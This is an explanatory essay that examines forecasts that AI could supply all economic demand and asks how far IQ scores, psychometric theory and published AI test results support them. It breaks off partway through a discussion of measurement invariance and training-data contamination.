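# Could AI supply everything people demand, and what do IQ scores say about it?

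## What would it mean for AI to supply all demand, and where does IQ come in?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as reading, reasoning, writing and planning. The best-known systems today are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have extended them to work with images and software and to operate other programs. Some of the people who build and fund these systems expect AI, together with robots, to become able to supply all demand, meaning every good and service that people are willing and able to pay for. Supporters of this forecast often back it by comparing AI with human intelligence, usually in terms of IQ, a score that shows how a person's test result compares with those of a human population.

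Elon Musk, who runs the car and robot maker Tesla, made the most sweeping version of this forecast at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said companies would "make so many robots and AI that they will actually saturate human needs" (Euronews, 2026). He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026 and smarter than humanity as a whole within five years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been more guarded. In his essay *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), he expects the price of many goods to fall dramatically and everyone in 2035 to have access to as much intellectual capacity as all of humanity had in 2025.

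### Three readings of the claim

These forecasts conflate three claims. The capability reading is that for every task anyone pays for, some AI system or robot can do it to the standard the buyer expects. The supply reading adds that machines do those tasks more cheaply than people can, and in the quantity buyers want. The saturation reading is that output keeps growing until every want is met.

The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. Suppose a robot can clean a hotel room as well as a housekeeper can, but costs $40 a room while the housekeeper costs $12. The capability reading is then true of hotel cleaning, but hotels still hire housekeepers. If the robot's cost falls to $5 a room but factories have built only enough robots for one hotel in fifty, people still clean nearly all the rooms. Even if machines someday clean every room that guests book, some people will still want a holiday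 they cannot afford.

That last case depends on the distinction economists draw between wants and demand. Demand is what people will buy at a given price, so a hungry person's want for food doesn't count as demand if they have no money to pay for it. The supply reading could therefore be true in a world full of unmet wants. It even becomes easier to satisfy as people get poorer. If machines displaced most workers and left them with no other income, total demand might shrink until the machines could supply all of it. Presumably nobody who makes the forecast has this in mind. Altman sees the difficulty. He writes in *Three Observations* that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up", and he floats a "compute budget" that would entitle everyone on Earth to use a lot of AI. But who has the means to buy is a question of ownership and taxation, which advances in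 engineering can't settle.

Musk reasoned at Davos that economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. This is true more or less by definition if robots do all the work, but it gives only the size of total output, not what is produced or who receives it. Concluding that robots could meet all demand takes two more premises, that human wants have a ceiling (which economists call satiation) and that robots can make whatever people want most. The second premise fails for scarce goods such as houses by the sea, because someone who is outbid for one has an unmet want however many robots there are. In his essay, Altman expects land and luxury goods to become more expensive, perhaps dramatically, while most things get cheaper.

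One speaker's statements can also fit different readings. Hilotin (2026) reports in Gulf News that Musk, at a White House event in September 2026, promised an "age of abundance" in which AI would transform jobs without destroying them and would raise demand for human labour. That is hard to reconcile with a strict supply reading, because people whose labour is in demand are supplying part of what others buy. It is compatible with the capability reading, and perhaps with a loose version of the saturation reading.

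### Altman's logarithm and the standard deviation a year

None of this yet involves intelligence tests. The link comes from the idea that intelligence is a quantity which money can increase, and Altman's essay is the plainest statement of that idea. His opening observation is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are computing power for training, data, and computing power for running the finished model. Written out, the claim is

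I = a + b × log₁₀(R),

where R stands for resources and a and b are constants. Going from 1 unit of resources to 10 adds b to intelligence, and going from 10 to 100 adds the same b again. So each equal step up costs ten times as much as the step before. Two further observations make this bearable for investors. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, Altman writes, and as an example he gives a 150-fold fall in the price of a token (a word or fragment of a word) between early 2023 and mid-2024, which is well above the tenfold rate. And the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" is, in his phrase, super-exponential.

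The essay gives no unit for intelligence, but Altman used IQ as one at a press appearance, saying that "every year we move one standard deviation of IQ". He called this "not scientifically accurate" and "just a vibe or spiritual answer". *Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, Kowatek's repost of a news article, quotes the remark and reports that many experts regard IQ as a misleading measure of what a model can do.

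A rough calculation from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points the same way. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates a gain of about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. The estimate, which its author says has "big error bars", comes from comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams where the spread of human results is known. If both this estimate and Altman's pace were right, effective compute would have to grow tenfold a year. Later OpenAI models also gained about one standard deviation each on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. But people who enter programming contests are not representative of the general population, so a standard deviation among them is not equivalent to a standard deviation of IQ.

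### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is only a measure of how far a person's test result is from the average, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results spread around their average. The publisher of a test first gives it to a large sample of people who resemble the population, usually one age group at a time. The publisher then ranks the raw results (the number of correct answers), works out what share of the sample each one beats, and assigns the IQ that has the same share below it on a bell-shaped normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Psychologists call this procedure norming. If 41 correct answers beat 84% of the sample, they correspond to an IQ of 115, because 84% of a normal curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. In symbols, IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, or negative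 if the result is below it.

Every IQ score is therefore a measure of rarity. About 16% of people score above 115, about 2.3% above 130 and a little over 0.1% above 145. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, a 2026 essay, rounds these to one person in 6, one in 40 and one in 750, and proposes measuring an AI system's IQ by how rare a human must be to match it.

Altman's remark looks odd under the same arithmetic. A system that began at the human average and gained one standard deviation a year would reach 160 after four years, a level that the normal curve predicts for about one person in 32,000. After six years it would reach 190, or one person in a billion. Above about 195, the curve predicts fewer than one such person among everyone now alive, so "another standard deviation of IQ" no longer describes anyone. Real tests run short of data at much lower scores. In a norming sample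 of 2,000 people, one expects fewer than three above 145, so a publisher who reports scores much higher than that relies almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

A deeper objection, which applies to people as well as machines, is that IQ has no zero. Mike Brock makes it in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026). A person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70, because nobody has defined what "twice" would mean here. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard, so the steps show the order of hardness but not the amount. Lippmann (1922) had already warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because the results are numbers, it is easy to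 mistake an intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales. Brock takes the precise version of the objection from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts are composed of smaller amounts, as lengths are, and that psychologists had built their instruments without first finding out whether intelligence is like that.

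This seems to weaken Altman's claim considerably. If we take any scale on which intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources and replace each value I with 10 raised to the power I, every model keeps its rank, but intelligence now rises as a power of resources. Rankings alone give no reason to prefer one scale to the other. The claim about the logarithm therefore has a definite content only after somebody has fixed a scale, and IQ fixes one by convention, using the bell curve.

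The relation between resources and economic value does not depend on the scale used for intelligence, since both can be measured in money. If each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources and yields ten times the value, returns on investment are constant. If value grows faster than any exponential, returns must eventually rise. That is why Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. But this is a claim about returns to capital that could be stated without mentioning intelligence, and he offers no figures for it.

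### The general factor

IQ only ranks people on a test, but psychologists care about it because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Charles Spearman noticed this in schoolchildren in 1904, and the statistical factor he drew from the pattern is now called the general factor, or g. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that researchers begin by treating intelligence as whatever ability lets people score well on these tests. "Intelligence is what the tests test," he wrote. He called this definition narrow and meant it to serve only until observation, by which he had in mind such correlations, allowed a wider one.

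A small example shows how it works. Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and visual puzzles. A correlation runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one), leaving negative values aside. Let vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Spearman's hypothesis is that each person's score on a test is the sum of two parts, a contribution from g and a contribution from something specific to that test, and that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. The loading of a test is its correlation with g. Call the three loadings v, a and p. Because g is the only thing any two tests share, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings:

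v × a = 0.56

v × p = 0.48

a × p = 0.42

Multiply the first equation by the second and divide by the third. Everything cancels except v², which comes to 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so v = 0.8. Then a = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and p = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. The square of a loading is the share of the differences between people on that test which g accounts for: 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles. (Boring himself read a correlation of 60 percent as meaning 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. Present practice squares it.)

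Adding the test scores together brings out what the tests have in common, because the parts specific to each test are unrelated and tend to cancel. In the example, the sum of the three scores correlates with g at about 0.86, higher than any single score. With twelve tests, four at each loading, the correlation is 0.96. Boring gave the same reason for building intelligence tests from batteries of tests, and concluded that there is no test of pure intelligence.

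Three tests cannot show that g exists, because three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution. The hypothesis can be checked only with a fourth test. If the fourth correlates with vocabulary at 0.40, its loading must be 0.5, so it should correlate with arithmetic at 0.35 and with puzzles at 0.30. In real batteries, verbal tests correlate with one another more strongly than g alone would predict, and the same is true of spatial tests and of memory tests. Psychologists therefore put a layer of broad abilities between g and the single tests. The current version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Kuncel, Bazian and Hazboun, in a chapter on cognitive ability in hiring, describe it as a hierarchy that runs from one unitary ability down to highly specific ones, some of which not everybody has. The broad abilities in the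 middle include reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed. Two people with an IQ of 115 may have very different profiles of these broad abilities, which the single score doesn't show.

Brock accepts the pattern of correlations but denies that it reveals g to be a substance that each person has in some amount. He cites a 2006 model by Han van der Maas and colleagues that produces the same pattern without a general factor. In the model, separate mental processes help one another develop, so a child who gets ahead in one tends to get ahead in the rest. We can't tell from the correlations alone which account is right.

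Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* replies, in effect, that we can talk about intelligence without treating it as a substance, because concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother, for example, whether or not anyone has a theory of the essence of strength. This seems right for comparisons where one party is ahead on nearly everything. It helps less when one party is far ahead on some things and behind on others, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI is such a case. That paper treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and denies that this ability can be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices.

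The most careful attempt to find a number free of such choices supports the denial. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its expected performance across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. But how simple an environment is depends on the formal computer used to judge it. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015, as Notes from the Circus relates, that changing that computer can reorder the agents, and can even give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum. Even if nobody would choose such a perverse computer in practice, someone still has to choose one, so the ranking depends on which tasks they think matter.

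### What IQ leaves out

An IQ score also depends on when the test was normed. In the 1980s James Flynn compared American test results across decades and found that the average had risen by nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978, about three points a decade. Researchers have since found similar gains in many countries, and in a few of them a later decline. Publishers re-norm their tests to keep the average at 100, so the same raw performance earns a lower IQ against a newer sample. Few psychologists believe that the typical American of 1932 was close to intellectually disabled, as a literal reading of the modern norms would suggest. Any reported IQ, including a machine's, is therefore incomplete without a date and a reference group.

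IQ tests hardly measure manual skill. Standard batteries test words, numbers, patterns and memory, with at most a timed block puzzle. Fuller versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model include touch and movement abilities, but IQ tests do not sample them. The omission does little harm when testing people, since nearly everyone who takes an IQ test can also carry a tray or turn a key, but it is a considerable gap when forecasting whether AI could supply everything people buy.

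Boring was already uneasy about what the single score leaves out. He compared intelligence to power as physicists define it, the amount of work done in a given time, and special abilities to the machines that put power to use. "It is folly to bet one's fortune on the power, forgetting the machine," he wrote. His example was the competent surgeons in the American army who scored low on its intelligence test. He said that they had acquired their skill relatively late and that their value was not in question.

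### How well IQ predicts performance at work

Psychologists who study hiring have tried to measure how test scores relate to job performance, which most studies judge by supervisors' ratings. The classic figure is a correlation of 0.51, from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), a review of 85 years of research. The review took the figure from an analysis for the US Department of Labor covering more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which made up about 62% of the total. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs, 0.40 for semi-skilled jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

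The correlation of 0.51 is an adjusted figure. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) retraces how Hunter arrived at it. The average correlation in the data was 0.28. Hunter raised this to 0.36 to correct for noise in supervisors' ratings, which weakens a correlation. That adjustment has a sound basis. He then raised the figure by another 42%, to 0.51, to correct for restriction of range. If employers have already turned away the low scorers, the remaining workers differ less in ability than the applicants did, so the test looks less useful than it was.

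Sackett and colleagues object that the employers in these studies had not used the test to hire anybody. Most of the people tested already held their jobs, and where applicants took the test, the employer did not see the results. The range of scores could therefore shrink only indirectly, through whatever other hiring method the employer had used. Hunter's adjustment would be correct only if that method correlated at 0.80 or more with the ability test, but the highest such correlations they could find were around 0.50. They dropped the adjustment, included jobs at all levels of complexity, added later American and European data, and arrived at 0.31. A modest correction for indirect shrinkage, combined with a harsher assumption about noise in the ratings, raised the figure only to 0.36.

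The correlation is even lower in newer data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people, and reports an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction.

The lower estimate is still disputed. Kulikowski argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that it depends on too many subjective decisions, and Cucina and Hayes list paradoxes they think follow from it in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*. In September 2025 they and several other specialists published a joint reply, *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). On the 42% adjustment, Sackett and colleagues appear to have the stronger case, because it rests on a plain fact about how the studies were run. That doesn't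 mean 0.31 holds for every job. Schmidt and Hunter's values vary with job complexity, which suggests that tests matter a good deal more for engineers than for porters.

The disagreement matters less for the argument about AI than one might expect. For each estimate, the table shows the share of variation in job performance associated with differences in test scores, and the chance that a worker with an IQ of 130 outperforms the average worker. The calculations assume that test scores and job performance follow bell curves and that applicants resemble the general population.

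| Estimate | Correlation | Share of differences in performance | Chance that IQ 130 beats the average worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 88% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 74% |
| *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* | 0.22 | 5% | 67% |

Even on the most favourable figure, about three quarters of the differences between workers go with something other than the score.

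These are also correlations among people, so they reflect only differences between them. Almost every office worker can remember what the manager said yesterday, and almost every cleaner can open a cupboard. Because such abilities hardly vary among workers, they add almost nothing to any correlation with performance, but a machine that lacked them would fail at the job whatever its test score. Boring saw a version of this problem in animals. He wrote that an animal that solves a maze has shown a special ability, and that the maze doesn't count as a test of intelligence until observation establishes the correlation for that kind of creature. The same requirement seems to apply to machines.

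### From a test score to abundance

The popular argument that moves from IQ scores to universal supply can now be set out as a chain:

1. An AI system scores higher than most people on an IQ test.
2. So it has high general ability.
3. So it is competent at the work people are paid to do with their minds.
4. So, given a body, it is competent at physical work too.
5. So machines can supply everything people will pay for, cheaply and in sufficient quantity.
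6. So everyone's wants will be met.

If any step in the argument from IQ fails, the conclusion is unproved but could still be true. A dishwasher cleans plates without having an IQ, and a collection of narrow machines might in principle supply much of what people demand without any of them having general ability. Someone who rejects the argument from IQ therefore still has to look at what machines do in offices, kitchens and warehouses to judge whether AI could supply everything.

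The step from 1 to 2 assumes that the correlations that define g, which psychologists found in people, also hold for machines. The step from 2 to 3 requires a link between ability and job performance, which is moderate at best in people and has to be measured separately in AI systems. IQ tests give no support for the step from 3 to 4, because they don't test the use of the hands. The step from 4 to 5 is a matter of economics rather than psychology, and depends on the price of an hour of robot work, the number of robots, and the land, energy and materials they would use. The last step replaces demand with wants, and it would fail even with perfect machines if some people had no money to spend, or if two people wanted the same house by the sea.

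## What happens when AI systems take IQ tests?

The argument from IQ starts with a machine that scores higher than most people on a test. Machines have been able to get ordinary scores for over twenty years. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 across twelve tests, against a human average of about 100. Nobody, including the people who wrote the program, thought it had general intelligence.

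### A short program with an average IQ

The program sorted questions by keyword. If a question contained words such as "number" and "sequence", the program treated it as a number series and tried a short list of rules: equal steps (7, 10, 13, 16), equal ratios (3, 6, 12, 24), squares, cubes, and series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. It solved word puzzles by brute force, using a list of 25,143 words. In a typical puzzle, it had to find two letters that complete "ma", "fa" and "chara", and it could search the list until "de" fitted all three.

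The program could not handle most other kinds of question, including grids of numbers, directions, comparisons, codes, odd-one-out questions and pictures. When it could not process a question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which was a fifth of a point for a question with five options. They also retyped most of the questions in a form the program could read.

The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but 84, 60 and 59 on three others. Sanghi and Dowe found that it did well on tests heavy in mathematics and logic and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

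In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to put their systems through IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that an undergraduate had already done so with a short program that took a quarter of a semester's work. They took her success as evidence that the tests suit people and not machines. The choice of test matters a great deal. Twelve years after her program, MIT Technology Review's *IQ Test Result* (2015) reported that an advanced AI system had matched the score of a four-year-old child.

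### How TrackingAI tests a chatbot

Many of the IQ scores now in the news come from TrackingAI, a website where Maxim Lott publishes test results for AI models. It uses a free online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 visual puzzles. In the sample puzzle, eight boxes of a three-by-three grid contain shapes, and the test-taker picks the ninth from six options. People have 25 minutes and lose no points for wrong answers. Mensa Norway describes the result as an indication of ability and not a substitute for a professional test.

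Models that accept images get the original pictures, while text-only versions get written descriptions, according to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026). If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may repeat the question up to ten times and score the latest answer. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that the published figure is an average of the seven most recent runs. It criticizes the site for giving no margin of error and not explaining how it converts answers into IQ points.

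Describing a picture puzzle in words may solve part of it. Someone who writes "bottom row: black square, black square, empty box" has already picked out the shapes and decided that shape, colour and position are what matter. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe worried that defining a picture symbolically might help their program too much, and they left picture questions out.

The Mensa puzzles are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data. Lott therefore wrote a new set of questions and kept them off the internet. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* says that he designed this offline test to be as hard as the Mensa one. The comparison depends on the tests being equally hard, because a model would score lower on a harder offline test even if neither test had been in its training data.

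### From 136 to the top of the scale

The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported that OpenAI's o1 model answered 25 of the 35 puzzles correctly. Its successor, o3, scored 136 on its release in April 2025, but only 116 on the offline test. GPT-4o, an older model, had a wider gap, scoring 95 and only 64 offline. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) listed o3 at 135 by early June, and Electronics360 (2025) listed it at 133 on 1 July. One model's running average drifts this much, so a difference of two or three points between two models means very little.

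In April 2026, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode, working from descriptions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, working from pictures, shared first place at 145. This is the test's ceiling, because Mensa Norway reports scores only between 85 and 145. TrackingAI evidently uses its own conversion, since its published results also fall outside that range. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 Pro 147, and some models have scored in the 60s and 70s. But a different conversion doesn't add harder puzzles, so the test can't show whether a model that solves all 35 is slightly or vastly better than a person who scores 145.

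Scores bunch together near the top of any test that has become too easy, so the ceiling could also explain why the leading models scored so similarly in 2026. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) stresses how tightly they now cluster, and Bug takes this as a sign that the best models are converging, a popular reading that may also be correct.

Scores on the offline test seem to have had more room to rise. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on it, making it the first model to pass 130. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and other recent models scored between about 117 and 123. From o3 to GPT-5.6, the offline score rose by 20 points in fifteen months, or 16 points a year, which is close to the one standard deviation a year that Altman called "just a vibe".

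But extending such a trend is risky. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš fitted straight lines to TrackingAI's scores up to September 2025. The line for the offline test gave 140 for June 2026, not far above what GPT-5.6 scored a month later. The line for the Mensa test reached 170 by September 2026, a score that is not possible on that test.

### Pictures or words

The most striking feature of the April 2026 results is how far a model's score can depend on the form of the puzzles. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* gives the full list, in which eight models appear twice:

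| Model | Score from descriptions | Score from pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Six of the eight models score higher when the puzzles are described in words than when they are shown as images. For Claude 4.6 Opus the difference is 48 points, enough to move it from the top 3% of people to the bottom eighth. Nobody would accept an IQ test for people if scores depended this much on whether the examiner showed the puzzles or read them aloud.

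GPT-5.4 Pro shows the opposite pattern, scoring 73 on the public test, 72 points below its offline score. The 73 is hard to accept as a measure of reasoning because it lies below the bottom of Mensa Norway's own scale, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a version of the same model, scored 133 from descriptions. A fault in the testing is more likely, such as refusals or answers that the scoring software misread, though Ekonomim reports no cause. According to an unconfirmed report in Money.bg (2026), the next model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 130 on the offline test and also 73 on the public one. Two successive models are unlikely to both score 73 by chance, so the same fault may have affected both, or an old figure may have stayed on the chart under a new name.

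Models' scores have improved faster on puzzles shown as pictures than on puzzles described in words. In a June 2025 TrackingAI table that Mr Branding (2025) reproduces, the best picture score was 97, and o3 scored 133 with descriptions but 86 with pictures. Ten months later the best picture score was 145. Models could already solve many of these puzzles from descriptions, so much of the later gain probably came from reading the images correctly.

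### A full battery

Psychologists' intelligence tests include more than matrix puzzles. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the one clinical psychologists use most, has separate subtests for vocabulary, general knowledge, memory, visual reasoning and speed. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* showed in an early trial how lopsided the results can be when only verbal subtests are used. ChatGPT earned the maximum score on two of them, one on general knowledge and one on what pairs of things have in common.

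Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, gave eleven subtests of the fourth edition to six models of 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. They left out the subtests that require a hand, such as arranging blocks or copying symbols, and so had no measure of processing speed. On each subtest the average person scores 10, the standard deviation is 3, and 19 is the maximum. The results for two of the models show the pattern:

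| Subtest | Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Explain what two things have in common | 15 | 14 |
| Vocabulary | Define words | 16 | 19 |
| Information | Answer general-knowledge questions | 19 | 19 |
| Comprehension | Explain social rules and everyday situations | 19 | 19 |
| Digit Span | Repeat and reorder digits | 19 | 19 |
| Arithmetic | Solve sums in the head | 19 | 17 |
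| Letter-Number Sequencing | Sort a mixed string of letters and numbers | 19 | 16 |
| Matrix Reasoning | Complete a pattern in a grid | 1 | 8 |
| Visual Puzzles | Choose pieces that make up a shape | 2 | 2 |
| Figure Weights | Work out what balances a pair of scales | 6 | 10 |
| Picture Completion | Spot the missing part of a picture | 1 | 1 |

On the IQ scale, GPT-4o scored 141 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 58 for perceptual reasoning. The average of the three is 116, the score of a fairly bright person. A person with that score could see that a door in a picture is missing its handle, but GPT-4o mostly could not.

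These models are now old. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested newer ones, replacing the Wechsler test with a new battery of 428 multiple-choice questions along similar lines. Some are far harder than anything in a test for people. The memory tasks, for instance, use strings of up to 1,600 items. The results are percentages of correct answers and can't be converted to IQ, because the battery has no human norms. Accuracy improved between Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and its Gemini 3.1 Pro, the oldest and newest of the six Gemini models in the study. It rose to 100% on all four memory tasks and from 53% to 80% on pictures with a missing part. On grid patterns, it rose from 29%, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing, to 80%.

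Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the models' grasp of visual scenes as largely stagnant, and suggest that more data and computing power may never fix it. Their own figures only weakly support that reading. The battery includes the same balance-scale problems in words and in pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90% of the word version and 69% of the picture version, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. Spotting the missing part is still one of the two weakest tasks, but most of its improvement came in the last three models. That subtest has only 49 pictures, so the margins of error are also wide, from 65% to 90% for the newest model.

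### An IQ without an IQ test

The investor and engineer Ryan Shea offers another kind of machine IQ on his site AI IQ, which spread quickly on social media in May 2026. Shea gives the models no IQ test at all. As VentureBeat describes the method, he takes results on 12 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and groups them into four dimensions: abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. A curve that he has drawn by hand turns each benchmark result into IQ points. The final figure is a plain average:

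IQ = ¼ × (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

Shea lowers the ceiling for benchmarks that he considers easy or open to contamination, and his method lowers a model's score when results are missing. In mid-May the site ranked GPT-5.5 first, at about 136, with Claude Opus 4.7 at about 132.

The estimated IQ depends on the curves used to convert percentages into IQ scores. Suppose a model solves 70% of the abstract problems, 40% of the mathematical ones, 80% of the programming ones and 50% of the academic ones, and that, for simplicity, one curve serves all four dimensions. Two designers agree that 0% should mean an IQ of 70 and 100% an IQ of 150. The first draws a straight line between these points, which puts 50% at 110. The second thinks hardly anyone could solve half of these problems, and so sets 50% at 130 and draws straight lines from there to the two endpoints.

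| Dimension | Problems solved | IQ on first curve | IQ on second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 70% | 126 | 138 |
| Mathematical | 40% | 102 | 118 |
| Programming | 80% | 134 | 142 |
| Academic | 50% | 110 | 130 |
| Average | | 118 | 132 |

The same answers score 14 points higher on the second curve. Changing the curve can also reverse a ranking. A model that solves every problem in two dimensions and 10% of those in the others scores 114 on the first curve and 116 on the second. One that solves half the problems in every dimension scores 110 on the first and 130 on the second.

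Norming settles such questions for a human test, but it would hardly work here because several of the benchmarks are research-level mathematics and science problems on which nearly everyone would score close to zero. Shea shows the shape of his curves, but VentureBeat notes that he has not published the exact formulas or underlying data.

Users like the site because it makes AI progress easier to follow. One of them, the technology commentator Thibaut Mélen, found progress "much easier to understand" this way than from another giant table. Buyers can also compare the number with price. GPT-5.5 costs over $30 for a standard amount of text, while several models with estimates between 112 and 120 cost between $1 and $5 and may be good enough for routine work. A rough index is useful for this, at least when the models are far apart, but it would be just as useful on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Calling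 the number an IQ adds only a comparison with people, even though no people took the test.

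## Does the same score mean the same thing for a machine as for a person?

A model and a person who both score 130 on the same test have given about the same number of right answers. People who quote such scores usually want to conclude that the two also have about the same ability. Psychologists faced the problem that equal scores might not mean equal ability long before language models existed, because they wanted to compare men with women, or people taking a test in their first language with people taking it in their second. They call the condition such comparisons must meet "measurement invariance".

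Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the standard definition. A test is invariant if

F(X | a, g) = F(X | a)

for every level of ability a and every group g, where X is the score and F is its distribution. Suppose we gather everyone who has exactly the same ability. Their scores will still differ, because some guess luckily and others misread a question. If the test is invariant, though, knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help us predict their score once we know their ability. Groups may still have different averages, since a group with more ability should score higher. Wu, Li and Zumbo, who discuss comparisons between countries, insist that researchers must demonstrate comparability and never assume it.

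### Two lines through the same score

Researchers usually check for invariance with a simpler model, in which the score on each question is a straight line plus noise:

X = α + λa + ε

The intercept α is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading λ is the number of points that one more unit of ability adds, and ε is noise. (If ability and scores are both in standard deviations, this loading equals the correlation that defined a test's loading on g.)

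If two groups have equal loadings (metric invariance), a given difference in ability produces the same difference in scores in both. One group may still score higher by a fixed amount at the same ability. If the intercepts are also equal (scalar invariance), that gap disappears and average scores become comparable. Strict invariance also requires equal measurement noise, and Meredith argued that fairness in hiring tests requires strict invariance. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for at least scalar invariance, or its counterpart for graded answers, before anyone interprets a direct comparison between people and language models.

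An invented example shows why equal loadings and intercepts both matter. Ignoring noise, a person with ability a scores 100 + 15a, and a certain kind of machine with the same ability scores 125 + 5a, where a is the number of standard deviations above the average person.

| Ability (a) | Person's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 125 |
| 1 | 115 | 130 |
| 2 | 130 | 135 |
| 3 | 145 | 140 |

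Suppose a person's score is 100 + 15a and a machine's is 125 + 5a, where a is ability in standard deviations from the human average. A person who scores 130 then has an ability of 2, higher than about 98% of people, while a machine with that score has an ability of 1, the same as a person who scores 115. Equal scores mean equal ability only at 137.5. Above that, the machine has more ability than a person with the same score, so a failure of invariance (equal ability giving unequal scores) doesn't always favour the machine. Gains aren't comparable either. A machine that goes from 130 to 135 has gained one standard deviation of ability, for which a person would need 15 more points. If the machine's score were 125 + 15a, gains would be comparable, but a score of 130 would still mean an ability of only one third.

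Nobody can tell from a total score of 130 which line applies. To estimate the lines, researchers need answers to each question from many people and many machines. They also need some questions that they have reason to think work the same way for both.

### Contamination and practice

A machine could end up on the line 125 + 5a just because much of the test was in its training data. Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes published puzzles, answer keys and discussions of both. Training adjusts the model to predict this text, so if a question appears often enough, the model may reproduce the answer without working it out. Close copies of a question can have the same effect, because the same rule solves both.

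Let c be the share of the test that the model has memorised, and M the IQ that full marks earn. If points convert to IQ at a constant rate, the model's score is

cM + (1 − c)(100 + 15a).

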